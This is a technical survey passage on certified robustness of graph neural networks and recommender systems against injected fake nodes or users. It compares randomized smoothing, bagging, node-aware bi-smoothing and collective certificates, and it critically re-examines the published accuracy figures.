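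## Edge-change certificates applied to added nodes, and why they fail

Researchers could certify predictions against changes to existing edges before they could certify them against added nodes in general node classification. Lai, Zhu and colleagues therefore adapted two older methods to node injection before presenting their own. One came from work on graph edges and the other from work on poisoned training data. Both adaptations give valid proofs, but only for very small budgets.

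### A vote over random copies

Both methods rely on voting. In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the graph, alters each one at random and runs an ordinary network, the base classifier, on every copy. The smoothed classifier returns the label that wins the most votes:

$$g_v(G)=\arg\max_{y}\ \Pr\big(f_v(\phi(G))=y\big),$$

where $f_v$ is the base classifier's label for node v and $\phi(G)$ is a random copy of the graph. The proof uses only the votes, so the base classifier can be any network.

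Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, designed sparsity-aware smoothing for graphs. It deletes each existing edge with one probability and adds each missing edge with another, much smaller one. Earlier methods used the same probability for both, which adds too many random edges to a sparse graph. On the 2,810-node version of Cora-ML, a probability of 1% would give each paper about 28 random links, compared with an average of about six real ones.

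There are too many possible copies to compute the exact vote shares, so Bojchevski and colleagues sampled a million copies and calculated a lower bound $p_A$ on the winner's share and an upper bound $p_B$ on the runner-up's. Each node's certificate therefore holds only with a chosen probability, which was 99% in their experiments. Certifying every test node in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes.

### The overlap argument

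The proof is simplest when the random copies only lose edges, each with probability $p_e$. Suppose an attacker adds $r$ edges to the graph $G$, giving $G'$. All $r$ added edges disappear in a share $q=p_e^{\,r}$ of the copies of $G'$. These copies look exactly like random copies of $G$, so the base classifier votes on them as it did before the attack.

In the other copies at least one added edge survives. No copy of $G$ ever contained that edge, so the original votes reveal nothing about how the base classifier will respond to it. The proof assumes the worst, which is that all these copies vote for the runner-up. After the attack, the winner has a share of at least $q\,p_A$, and the runner-up has at most $q\,p_B+(1-q)$. The prediction is safe if

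$$q\,(1+p_A-p_B)>1.$$

Suppose $p_e=0.9$, with 80% of the votes for biology and 10% for physics. If the attacker adds five edges, q is 0.590, so biology keeps at least 47.2% and physics gets at most 46.9%. The certificate barely holds with five edges, but a sixth lowers q to 0.531, and physics could then win by 52% to 43%.

### Why additions are harder to certify than deletions

If the attacker deletes r edges instead, every copy of $G'$ is a graph that could also have come from $G$. The original vote therefore already included such copies, although they made up only a share q of it. In the worst case, all the votes against the winner came from this share. The winner's share after the attack is then at least $1-(1-p_A)/q$, while the runner-up's is at most $p_B/q$, and the prediction is safe if

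$$q>1-p_A+p_B.$$

The table compares the two conditions for $p_e=0.9$ when the runner-up has all the remaining votes.

| Winner's share $p_A$ | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 37 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 58 | 6 |
| 0.9999 | 80 | 6 |
| 1 | no limit | 6 |

The number of edge deletions the defender can certify keeps rising as the vote becomes more decisive. For additions the number stops at six, because certification requires q to exceed 1/2 even when the vote is unanimous, and $0.9^7$ is only 0.478. A unanimous vote shows only how the base classifier treats graphs without the added edges, because the attacker's edges were never in the sample.

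Bojchevski and colleagues saw the same pattern when they certified changes to word features instead of edges. With a deletion probability of 0.8 and no random additions, they certified an average of 18.7 deleted words per node but only 2.1 added words, and the limit on additions at that setting is three. Letting 1% of the missing words appear at random lifted the limit, and the averages became 12.7 deletions and 4.9 additions.

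Random additions help much less with edges, because they have to be very rare. In one experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues added missing edges with probability 0.00002 and deleted existing ones with probability 0.4. An edge added by the attacker then appears in 0.002% of the copies of the clean graph and in 60% of the copies of the attacked one. If 0.002% of the votes on the clean graph go against the winner, they could all come from copies with that edge, and the winner could then lose on the attacked graph. To certify a single addition, the winner therefore needs more than 99.998% of the votes on the clean graph.

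Part of the difficulty comes from the graphs themselves and would remain even with a better proof. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that most nodes have few edges, which makes them easy targets.

The stronger deletion bound may also help against an attacker who adds edges. If the graph a defender receives already contains false edges, deleting them would restore the unknown clean graph. A certificate for 58 deletions on the received graph would therefore show that up to 11 injected nodes with five edges each had not changed the prediction. But the attacker also influences the votes on the received graph, and can make them close enough that the certificate fails. This approach can therefore confirm a particular prediction once the graph has been received, but it can't establish in advance how many predictions will survive an attack.

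### Adapting the proof to injected nodes

A graph with injected nodes is larger than the original, so its random copies can't match copies of the original. Lai, Zhu and colleagues solve this by placing ρ isolated nodes in the clean graph before the attack. In a message-passing network these nodes send nothing to the others, so they change no predictions. The attack then consists of adding at most ρτ edges, and the share of copies in which they all vanish is at least

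$$q=p_e^{\,\rho\tau}.$$

This share has to exceed 1/2 for the defender to certify a prediction. With $p_e=0.9$ and τ = 5, it is 0.59 for one injected node and 0.35 for two, so the defender can certify predictions against one injected node but not two.

This formula depends only on the total number of edges. The limit of six edges allows six injected nodes at τ = 1, three at τ = 2, two at τ = 3 and one at τ = 4, 5 or 6. At τ = 7 the defender can't certify against even one injected node. Like any proof for a total cap, this one covers hubs that the degree budget forbids. It also covers new edges between existing nodes.

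The defender could delete more edges, but the base classifier would soon have almost none left to use. The next table shows the minimum $p_e$ at τ = 5 and the average number of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges that would remain in each copy.

| Injected nodes (ρ) | $p_e$ must exceed | Edges left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.871 | 1,033 |
| 2 | 0.933 | 534 |
| 3 | 0.955 | 360 |
| 10 | 0.986 | 110 |

With 110 edges among 2,810 papers, nearly every paper is isolated, so the base classifier has to rely on the paper's own words. The defender might as well use a model that ignores citations, since such a model is immune to nodes added after training. In the experiments of Lai, Zhu and colleagues, edge deletion alone certified no predictions at τ = 5 once ρ exceeded 2.

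The formula treats the ρτ edges as unrelated, although they all attach to a few injected nodes. Deleting a node removes all its edges at once, and Lai, Zhu and colleagues based their own certificate on this.

### Features the attacker can choose

Many edge certificates assume that node features are fixed. *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) achieved a certified accuracy of 49% on Cora when an attacker could add or delete up to 15 edges. Its proof holds the features and the set of training nodes constant, so it doesn't cover a new node whose features the attacker has chosen.

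Counting the new features as changes would not work either. An average paper in Cora-ML contains about 51 of the 2,879 recorded words, so turning an isolated node with no words into an ordinary fake paper would take about that many additions. The averages that Bojchevski and colleagues could certify were between two and five. For continuous features, the number of changed values does not measure the size of the changes.

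The adapted overlap argument avoids this problem. When all of an injected node's edges vanish, its features can't affect any other node. When an edge survives, the proof already counts that vote for the runner-up, so worse features can't do more harm. The guarantee therefore covers arbitrary features, but it doesn't get stronger if the defender checks features or limits their size.

### Receptive fields that grow

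Some certificates get much better results by using the fact that, after training, only changes inside a node's receptive field can affect its prediction. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) applies this to certify many nodes at once, since an attacker who uses the budget in one part of the graph has less left for the rest. On Citeseer, this raised the average number of deleted word features that could be certified from 7 to 351.

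The method needs a receptive field that stays valid under every allowed attack, so Schuchardt and colleagues define it as the union of all the fields an attacker could produce. If the attacker can add edges, any node can become a neighbour of any other, and the union is the whole graph. The method then loses its advantage, so they don't allow edge additions.

An injected node causes the same problem. With two edges, it can bring any other node within two steps of a target. Even with one edge, it could attach to any target, so it belongs to every target's union. Lai, Pan and colleagues say the earlier collective method does not apply to node injection because of this growth.

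The union greatly exaggerates what a single attack can do. In a two-layer network, an injected node with five edges can send messages to its five neighbours and their neighbours. If those five have the average number of links in Cora-ML, that makes about 33 of the 2,810 papers. The attacker can choose which ones, but can't reach them all with one node. A proof that considers one wiring at a time can use this limit, although finding the worst wiring over many targets is a hard optimisation problem.

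Schuchardt and colleagues justify leaving out additions partly by saying, as earlier work did, that they are "less relevant in practice". But Bojchevski and colleagues say that in many applications an attacker can add edges more easily than remove them. Their view is more convincing for platforms where anyone can open an account.

### Attacks before training

In a poisoning attack, even a small receptive field offers no protection, because one injected node can change the weights behind every prediction.

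The overlap argument still works, with the same condition on q, because it assumes nothing about how the base classifier turns a graph into labels. Lai, Zhu and colleagues treat training and prediction as a single function. They train a new network on each random copy and count its prediction as one vote. If all the added edges are deleted, and training skips isolated nodes, the network learns exactly what it would have learned from the clean graph.

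Certifying against poisoning takes much more computation than certifying against evasion, since every vote needs its own trained network. Lai, Zhu and colleagues used 1,000 copies for poisoning, compared with 100,000 for evasion. Fewer copies give looser bounds on the vote shares, so fewer predictions pass the test at the same q.

### Bagging over nodes

The other adaptation uses bagging, in which many models train on random samples of the data and vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that bagging protects against poisoned training examples, because most small samples contain none of them. Lai, Zhu and colleagues apply the proof to graphs by treating each node and its edges as one training example.

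If each model trains on k draws with replacement from n nodes, the share of samples that contain none of the ρ injected nodes is

$$q=\Big(\frac{n}{n+\rho}\Big)^{k}.$$

Jia and colleagues derive a condition for inserted examples that is the same as the one for added edges, $q(1+p_A-p_B)>1$, apart from a small rounding term. As with edges, the certificate covers more deletions than insertions. For a graph of 2,995 nodes, samples of 100 and vote shares of 0.999 and 0.001, their formulas certify against 180 deleted nodes but only 20 inserted ones, and a unanimous vote doesn't raise the limit on insertions.

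Larger samples reduce the number of injected nodes the defender can certify against. With a unanimous vote, the maximum is 20 for samples of 100 nodes, six for samples of 300 and two for samples of 1,000. But small samples keep few edges. The defender must drop every edge that doesn't have both ends in the sample, or links from injected nodes would get through. A sample of 100 papers from Cora-ML's 2,995 would contain about nine of its 8,416 citation links.

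This explains why bagging does better on images. Jia and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when an attacker could change, delete or insert 100 training examples. Their samples also had 100 examples each, but MNIST has 60,000 training images, and a digit classifier doesn't need links between them. The attacker controlled about 0.17% of the data, and the same share of Cora-ML would be five papers.

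The degree budget τ doesn't appear in the bagging formula. An injected node counts as one poisoned example whether it has one edge or is linked to the whole graph. Lai, Zhu and colleagues call the resulting attacker "exaggerated", because a platform that caps connections would never allow a node to link to the whole graph. The proof is still valid under a cap, and would be useful where no cap exists, but enforcing a cap doesn't strengthen the guarantee. The proof also applies only to poisoning. In the tests by Lai, Zhu and colleagues, the method certified no predictions on Cora-ML at ρ = 10.

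Some of bagging's weakness comes from the way it draws samples. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) derived an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples that ordinary bagging can tolerate. They made bagging more robust by replacing the random draws with a fixed, hash-based rule that controls how many samples any one example can influence.

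### A hard problem and a loose proof

A certificate can fail because the attack would succeed or because the proof is too cautious. The second reason is easy to overlook for the overlap argument because its bounds are tight in a technical sense. Wang, Jia and colleagues prove that no method can certify more edge changes than theirs using the same random noise and only the vote shares, without assumptions about the base classifier. Jia and colleagues prove the equivalent result for bagging.

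The worst base classifier in such a proof can be very unlike a real network. Its answer could change whenever a single added edge survives, even if that edge is ten steps from the target. A two-layer network can't do this. The bound is tight when the defender knows nothing about the classifier, but it is loose for most networks that defenders use.

Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Message-Interception Smoothing*, obtain stronger results by using what is known about message passing. They assume the attacker controls all the features of a few existing nodes. They then delete edges at random and calculate the probability Δ that any message from those nodes reaches the target. Distant nodes are less dangerous because their messages cross more edges, any of which may be deleted. The prediction is safe if Δ is less than half the gap between $p_A$ and $p_B$. The method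 can't certify node injection as it stands, because the edges of the attacked graph must be known, and an attacker who adds edges can create as many new routes as the budget allows.

For a single target, though, the effect of the worst wiring isn't hard to bound. In a two-layer network that averages over neighbours, with $p_e=0.9$ and τ = 5, an injected node has the most effect when it links to the target and four of the target's neighbours. A message along the direct edge arrives with probability 0.1, and one along each two-step route with probability 0.01. The chance that none arrives is at least $0.9\times0.99^4$, or 0.865. With four such nodes, Δ is at most 0.44, so a nearly unanimous vote is safe. With five, the bound rises to 0.52 and the certificate fails.

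Changing only the proof therefore raises the number of injected nodes the smoothed classifier is certified against from one, under the overlap argument, to four.

A better proof can't extend the guarantee much further. If seven injected nodes each link directly to the target, at least one of these edges survives in 52% of the copies. If nothing limits the injected nodes' features, a single surviving message can be strong enough to decide the vote in each of those copies. The attacker then wins, so no proof can certify this classifier against seven nodes. To guarantee predictions against larger budgets, the defender also has to change how the classifier makes its random copies.

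## Node-aware bi-smoothing: random deletion of nodes and edges

Lai, Zhu and colleagues designed node-aware bi-smoothing to remove all of an injected node's edges together. The defender makes random copies of the graph by deleting each node with probability $p_n$ and each edge with probability $p_e$, then takes a vote over the predictions on those copies, as in edge deletion.

Deleting a node here means removing all its edges. The node stays in the copy, so the base classifier can still label it from its own features. The deletion applies equally to injected nodes, genuine nodes and the target, because the defender doesn't know which nodes are fake.

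### The chance that every injected edge vanishes

Take one injected node with τ edges to existing nodes. With probability $p_n$ the defender deletes the node, and all its edges go with it. If the node survives, each edge can still vanish in two ways, because the defender may delete either the edge itself or the existing node at its other end. The edge escapes both with probability $(1-p_e)(1-p_n)$, so it vanishes with probability

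$$1-(1-p_e)(1-p_n)=p_e+p_n-p_ep_n.$$

The τ edges lead to different existing nodes, so the chance that all of them vanish is this number to the power τ. For ρ injected nodes, the chance that no injected edge survives is therefore at least

$$\tilde p=\big(p_n+(1-p_n)(p_e+p_n-p_ep_n)^{\tau}\big)^{\rho}.$$

Suppose $p_n=p_e=0.9$ and τ = 5. If an injected node is not deleted, each of its edges is removed with probability 0.99, and all five are removed with probability 0.951. The node is therefore harmless with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.951 = 0.9951, and ten such nodes are all harmless with probability 0.952. If the defender deleted only edges, with the same $p_e$, the probability for ten nodes would be 0.005.

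The power ρ treats the injected nodes as independent, although several of them may link to the same existing node. Shared neighbours only help the defender, because deleting one removes several injected edges. For example, suppose two injected nodes have one edge each, with $p_n=0.5$ and $p_e=0$. If they link to different existing nodes, both edges are removed with probability 0.75² = 0.5625. If they link to the same one, the probability rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. The product is therefore the worst case for the defender. An edge between two injected nodes doesn't lower the probability either, since it uses part of the degree budget without reaching an existing node.

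### From the probability to a certificate

The overlap argument now works as it did for edges, with $\tilde p$ in place of q. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ again as the bounds on the top two vote shares, Lai, Zhu and colleagues certify the prediction if

$$\tilde p\,(p_A-p_B+1)>1.$$

As with edges, no prediction can have a certificate unless $\tilde p>1/2$.

This condition is slightly too generous because it assumes that the copies without injected edges are a representative sample of all copies. In these copies, the defender is more likely to have deleted the existing nodes that the attacker linked to. Suppose $p_n=0.5$ and $p_e=0$, and the attacker adds one node with one edge, to paper u. Biology wins the original vote by 70% to 30%, and all the votes for physics come from copies in which u has been deleted. Here $\tilde p$ is 0.75, and 0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05, so the formula certifies the prediction.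 But the injected edge survives in 25% of the copies, all of which contain u and therefore originally voted for biology. If those copies switch to physics, physics wins by 55% to 45%.

A safe version is easy to derive. Make one copy of the clean graph and one of the attacked graph with the same random choices. The two can lead to different votes only if an injected edge survives, which happens in at most a share $1-\tilde p$ of such pairs. Each of these pairs can at worst turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if

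$$p_A-p_B>2(1-\tilde p).$$

This also requires $\tilde p>1/2$, so the largest budget the defender could certify stays the same. With $p_n=p_e=0.9$ and τ = 5, the correction raises the lead the winner needs from 5 to 10 percentage points at ρ = 10, and from 63 to 78 points at ρ = 100. The correction matters little when the vote is nearly unanimous.

### What a degree budget buys

The table shows the largest number of injected nodes for which $\tilde p$ exceeds 1/2.

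| Deletion | τ = 5 | τ = 10 | No limit on τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes and edges ($p_n=p_e=0.9$) | 141 | 72 | 6 |
| Nodes only ($p_n=0.9$) | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Edges only ($p_e=0.9$) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If degree is unlimited, an injected node that escapes deletion will almost certainly keep some of its edges, so $\tilde p$ is only $0.9^{\rho}$. If each injected node can have at most five edges, the 10% that escape deletion usually lose all their edges anyway. This raises the limit on injected nodes from 6 to 141 with the same noise.

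Doubling τ from 5 to 10 roughly halves the number of nodes. At these settings, an injected edge survives only if the defender keeps the edge and both its ends, which has a probability of 0.1³, or one in a thousand. With about 700 injected edges, there is an even chance that at least one survives, and both 141 nodes with five edges each and 72 nodes with ten each give just over 700. The total number of edges therefore matters more than how the attacker distributes them when τ is small. At τ = 100, the limit is ten nodes, with 1,000 edges in all.

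### Results for attacks after training

For evasion attacks, Lai, Zhu and colleagues trained a GCN on a fresh random copy of the graph in each round, so that it would learn to handle missing edges. They used 50 labelled papers per class for training and 50 for validation, and tested on the rest. They counted the GCN's predictions on 100,000 random copies as votes, with a confidence level of 99%. The smoothed classifier abstains if a vote is too close for a statistical test to identify the winner.

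The table shows certified accuracy in percent at τ = 5, with each method's best settings. The ρ = 0 column shows clean accuracy.

| Graph | Deletion | ρ = 0 | ρ = 3 | ρ = 5 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Edges only | 80.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Nodes and edges | 73.5 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 72.9 |
| Citeseer | Edges only | 70.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Nodes and edges | 67.4 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

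Lai, Zhu and colleagues also report the average certifiable radius, which is the average number of injected nodes that a test prediction can withstand, counting wrong predictions as zero. At τ = 5 it was 100.6 on Cora-ML and 31.6 on Citeseer, compared with less than 1 for edge deletion alone. At τ = 10 it fell to 51.4 and 17.0. The Cora-ML results fit the limits in the previous table, since the average would be 103 if about 73% of predictions had a limit of 141 nodes.

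### A smoothed classifier that ignores the links

The smoothing that makes the certificates possible considerably reduces accuracy. In the same study, an ordinary GCN classified 81.6% of Cora-ML papers correctly, eight points more than the smoothed one. In later work on attacks that change edges, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe this trade-off as a key obstacle to using certified models in practice. Their method, AuditVotes, is designed to recover some accuracy by rewiring each random copy before classification and discarding votes in which the base classifier has little confidence.

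A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a more demanding baseline. This plain neural network classifies each paper by its own words, so injected nodes can't change its predictions at test time, and its clean accuracy is also its certified accuracy at every budget. Lai, Zhu and colleagues accept that a smoothed network is worth using only if it beats the MLP, and they discarded settings that didn't.

| Graph | MLP, any ρ | Bi-smoothing, ρ = 0 | Bi-smoothing, ρ = 10 |
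|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 69.1 | 73.5 | 72.9 |
| Citeseer | 66.0 | 67.4 | 66.6 |

The real gain in certified accuracy at ρ = 10 is therefore about four points on Cora-ML and less than one on Citeseer, rather than the 73 and 67 points measured against edge deletion. Above 141 injected nodes, the certificate on Cora-ML fails completely, while the MLP still has 69.1%.

Even the four points probably don't come from the links of the test papers. At $p_n=0.9$, the defender deletes the target itself in 90% of the copies, which leaves it with no neighbours. A GCN with fixed weights labels an isolated paper from its own words alone, so all these copies vote for the same label and decide the result. The target's links therefore have no effect on the smoothed classifier's answer, and no number of injected nodes could change it. The certificate for up to 141 nodes is correct but greatly understates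 the classifier's robustness. Any advantage over the MLP must come from how the two networks were trained. The links can't have contributed much to training either, because an average training copy keeps only about eight of Cora-ML's 8,416.

This problem occurs at other settings too. A certificate against ρ injected nodes with τ edges each requires all the injected edges to vanish in more than half the copies. Under the same noise, a genuine node with ρτ edges loses all of them at least as often, because deleting that one node removes all its edges at once. To certify against ten nodes with five edges each, the defender therefore has to use so much noise that any paper with up to 50 edges is isolated in most copies. The smoothed label for that paper is then the one the network would give it without any edges.

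Proofs that count every surviving injected edge as a lost vote can therefore certify a fixed GCN only where the graph's links hardly matter. Certifying a classifier that relies on the graph requires more information, such as which targets an injected message can reach.

### Poisoning: one network for each copy

The certificate is more meaningful against poisoning, where the attack happens before training, because isolating the target doesn't determine its label when the network's weights can change. As with edge deletion, Lai, Zhu and colleagues treat training and prediction as a single function and train a new network for each vote, so the condition on $\tilde p$ also applies to poisoning.

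The poisoning certificates used only 1,000 copies because a network had to be trained on each one, so the classifier often abstained. Using more copies reduced the abstentions and increased certified accuracy. Lai, Zhu and colleagues say the method's main drawback is its running time and suggest replacing random sampling with a deterministic scheme. PGNNCert, a later method that splits the graph by a fixed rule, allows a direct comparison.

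They tested two ways of handling isolated nodes:

- Node-aware-include leaves isolated nodes out of training but still labels them afterwards. The network may do this badly, since it learned only from papers with links.
- Node-aware-exclude also leaves them out of the vote. If the target has no links in a copy, the network trained on that copy abstains.

Excluding isolated targets makes the remaining votes more decisive, but it also lets the attacker create votes that didn't exist before the attack, by injecting edges that connect a target that would otherwise have been isolated. The proof assumes that all the votes in copies with a surviving injected edge go to the runner-up, so it requires a limit on the number of new votes. Lai, Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker adds no more edges to an existing node than the node already has.

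Let $p_0$ be the probability that the target is isolated in a copy of the clean graph, and $p_0'$ the same probability if its number of links doubles. The exclude variant certifies a prediction if

$$\tilde p\Big(p_A-\frac{1-p_0'}{1-p_0}\,p_B+1-p_0'\Big)>1-p_0'.$$

For example, at $p_n=0.9$ and $p_e=0.1$, a paper with six links keeps at least one of them in 4.3% of the copies. With twelve links, it would keep at least one in 6.8%. Even if every vote before the attack goes to the same label, $\tilde p$ must exceed 0.61 for this paper, instead of 0.5.

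Lai, Zhu and colleagues say that almost all attacks respect the limit on edges to a target in order to stay stealthy. But this limit mainly protects nodes with few links, which attackers prefer to target. For example, a paper with two citations can receive at most two injected edges, however large ρ is. A platform can enforce τ by checking each new account, but to enforce this extra limit it would have to stop new accounts from linking to an existing user. In a citation network, nobody can stop ten new papers from citing an old paper that has only two links.

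### Results for poisoning

The table shows certified accuracy in percent at τ = 5, and the column for ρ = 0 again shows clean accuracy. Edge deletion and bagging are the two adapted methods from the previous section.

| Graph | Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 3 | ρ = 5 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | Edge deletion | 83.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Bagging | 74.4 | 35.4 | 16.3 | 0 |
| | Include | 77.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 35.1 |
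| | Exclude | 81.9 | 66.6 | 58.7 | 55.4 |
| Citeseer | Edge deletion | 74.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Bagging | 68.1 | 36.2 | 14.6 | 0.1 |
| | Include | 73.4 | 49.3 | 44.3 | 32.1 |
| | Exclude | 71.7 | 53.0 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

The include variant clearly improves on both earlier methods without assuming anything more about the attacker. Bagging is the fairer comparison at small budgets, since it still certified about a third of the predictions at ρ = 3. Bagging also covers injected nodes of unlimited degree, whereas the bi-smoothing figures hold only for τ = 5.

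Whether these certificates beat an MLP depends on whether the injected nodes are labelled. Lai, Zhu and colleagues point out that poisoning can harm an MLP too, because the injected features are arbitrary. But an MLP learns only from labelled papers, so the attack works only if the injected nodes have labels and the defender trains on them. Wang, Luo and colleagues argued in 2020 that attackers can rarely arrange this. If the injected nodes are unlabelled, the MLP keeps its accuracy of 69.1% on Cora-ML and 66.0% on Citeseer, which is more than either variant could certify at ρ = 10. Bi-smoothing is more useful where fake accounts can acquire false labels, as in the NIPA attack.

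### Resistance to HAO and doubts about the exclude figures

Lai, Zhu and colleagues also attacked their smoothed classifiers with HAO, which makes injected nodes resemble their neighbours. They added 10 to 50 nodes with at most five edges each. The table shows some of the results on Cora-ML, in percent.

| Model | $p_e$ | $p_n$ | No attack | HAO, ρ = 50 | Certified, ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
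| GCN | | | 81.6 | 76.4 | |
| ProGNN | | | 83.2 | 77.1 | |
| GNNGuard | | | 79.2 | 74.5 | |
| Include | 0.1 | 0.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 0 |
| Include | 0.8 | 0.9 | 57.1 | 54.3 | 31.1 |
| Exclude | 0.1 | 0.9 | 78.4 | 76.2 | 53.3 |

The setting with the best accuracy under attack, $p_e=0.1$ and $p_n=0.7$, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy to 50 injected nodes, but it could not certify any prediction against three or more because $\tilde p$ then falls below 1/2. The setting with the stronger certificate had a clean accuracy of 57.1%, well below the MLP. The same conflict appeared on Citeseer, where the best include setting kept 72.9% accuracy at ρ = 50, compared with 62.9% for a GCN, but certified nothing at ρ = 10.

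The attack was a fairly easy test, as it lowered even the undefended GCN's accuracy by only five points. Chen and colleagues had used HAO to bring GNNGuard down to about 51% on Cora, but they allowed up to 20 edges per injected node. The results show that moderate deletion helps against this version of HAO, but not how the classifier would do against an attacker who optimised against the voting itself.

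Some of the certified figures for the exclude variant contradict its theorem. With $p_e=0.1$ and $p_n=0.9$, $\tilde p$ drops below 1/2 at 19 injected nodes, so certified accuracy should be zero for 19 or more. The published figures for Cora-ML are 42.9% at ρ = 20, 30.0% at ρ = 30 and 2.1% at ρ = 50. The discrepancy may have arisen because vote shares were computed only among the copies in which the target had links, whereas the theorem uses shares among all copies.

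If so, the headline figure of 55.4% at ρ = 10 is also too high. A typical paper would produce only about 40 votes in 1,000 copies at this setting, too few for the theorem's bounds to certify the paper against ten injected nodes. The "include" figures don't have this problem, so the 35.1% on Cora-ML is better evidence of what bi-smoothing can guarantee against poisoning.

### Fake users in recommender systems

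A recommender system can be represented as a graph in which users and items are nodes and each rating is an edge. A fake user is an injected node, and τ is the number of items it may rate. Attackers add fake users before training to make the recommendations worse or to promote particular products. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that attackers usually design fake profiles to look like real ones, so they are hard to filter out.

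In *Trustworthy Graph Learning*, Lai (2025) used a promotion attack on a recommender trained on Yelp reviews. At the strongest setting tested, the promoted items' hit rate, which measures how often they appear in users' top ten, rose from 21% to 88%. With a defence that gave suspicious users less weight, it rose only to 36%, but such defences don't guarantee protection against a different attack.

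*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the first guarantee for recommenders. Its system trains many recommenders on random subsets of the users and suggests the N items that receive the most votes. For each user, the proof gives a number r such that at least r relevant items stay among the N recommendations, even if an attacker adds up to ρ fake users who each rate any number of items. Relevant items are ones that the user rated but that the system didn't see in training. The certified precision is r/N, the share of recommendations guaranteed to be relevant.

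The guarantee weakens gradually, unlike a certificate for a single label. On MovieLens-100k, a collection of film ratings by 943 users, Jia, Liu and colleagues used subsets of 200 users. With three fake users, just over half of the subsets contain at least one of them. An overlap certificate for a single label would fail there, because all the corrupted votes could go to one rival label. In PORE's default setting, each recommender votes for one item, and the combined system recommends ten. To push several good films out of the top ten, the attacker must split the corrupted votes among several replacements, so some of the good films may stay.

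Voting over subsets also barely changed accuracy here. With subsets of 300 users, 33.3% of the ten recommendations were relevant, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender trained on everyone. Small samples do less harm than in a citation network because each sampled user keeps all their ratings, while a sampled paper loses its links to every paper outside the sample.

Jia, Liu and colleagues suggested that limiting the ratings per fake user could strengthen the guarantee, since genuine users don't rate everything. Lai, Zhu and colleagues added such a limit by adapting the exclude variant to delete users with probability $p_n$ and ratings with probability $p_e$. The assumption about edges to existing users is unnecessary here, because fake users link to items and can't change how many ratings a genuine user has. The table shows certified precision in percent on MovieLens-100k, with τ =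 10 for bi-smoothing.

| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 3 | ρ = 5 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORE | 20.3 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Bi-smoothing | 20.9 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 1.8 |

Precision without an attack is lower than in the original PORE tests, at least partly because Lai, Zhu and colleagues held back 15% of each user's ratings for testing instead of 25%. Bi-smoothing did better at every budget, but the guarantees are small. A certified precision of 1.8% means that, on average, the proof guarantees one relevant film for every five or six users.

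The comparison also favours bi-smoothing because its attacker is much weaker. The average MovieLens user rated 106 films, so a fake user with τ = 10 is less than a tenth as active as a typical genuine one. A platform that applied this limit to all new accounts would soon stop its real customers from rating films. With a limit of 106 and $p_e=0.9$, a fake user that escaped deletion would lose all its ratings in about one copy in 70,000, so the guarantee would be almost no stronger than one that allowed unlimited ratings. To benefit from the limit, the defender would have to raise $p_e$ so far that nearly all the genuine ratings were deleted too.

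Neither method provides any guarantee against item promotion. Even with a proof that three relevant films will stay in a user's top ten, the attacker's items could take the other seven places. Jia, Liu and colleagues do not bound the number of users who see a promoted item, and leave that to future work.

The certificates for recommenders and for node classification are conservative for another reason. They calculate the worst attack separately for each user or paper and then average the results, although the attacker can add only one set of nodes to the graph. The fake users that do most harm to one person's recommendations may barely affect another's. Lai, Pan and colleagues later called the performance of such one-at-a-time certificates "very limited" and developed a method that certifies many targets against the same attack.

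## The collective certificate: one attack on many targets

Node-aware bi-smoothing checks each prediction separately against the worst attack on that prediction. With ten fake papers, the worst attack on any one target usually links all ten to it. If each fake paper can have only five edges, the attacker can do this to at most five targets at once, a limit that a node-by-node certificate doesn't take into account.

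Lai, Pan and colleagues instead count how many targets stay safe when one attacked graph has to serve for all of them. Let $\mathbb T$ be the set of targets and $g_v(G)$ the smoothed classifier's label for node v. The two ways of counting are related by

$$\sum_{v\in\mathbb T}\ \min_{G'}\ \mathbf 1\big[g_v(G')=g_v(G)\big]\ \le\ \min_{G'}\ \sum_{v\in\mathbb T}\mathbf 1\big[g_v(G')=g_v(G)\big],$$

where $G'$ ranges over the attacked graphs in B(ρ,τ). On the left, each target has its own worst graph. On the right, which is the collective count, the attacker has to choose one graph.

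Schuchardt and colleagues introduced collective certificates for deletions and feature changes. They found that limiting the perturbations per node strengthens the certificates. With a total budget of 1,000 edge deletions on Cora-ML, allowing only one deletion per node more than doubled the certified ratio. But their method can't cover injected nodes, because these enlarge receptive fields.

A collective certificate gives the number of safe targets without identifying them. It might prove that no attack can change more than 19 of 100 labels, even though an attacker could change any one of the 100. A bank that wants to protect a particular account still needs a certificate for that account.

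### The chance that a message arrives

Lai acknowledges in the slides that the proof builds on message-interception smoothing, which Scholten and colleagues presented in 2022. That method certifies a prediction by bounding the chance that an attacker's message reaches the target. The defender deletes edges at random and can also mask the features of random nodes, which blocks any false message that starts at those nodes.

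This approach needs few random copies. On Cora-ML, the certificates stopped improving after about 2,000 copies, which took 17 seconds, compared with up to 25 minutes for sparsity-aware smoothing.

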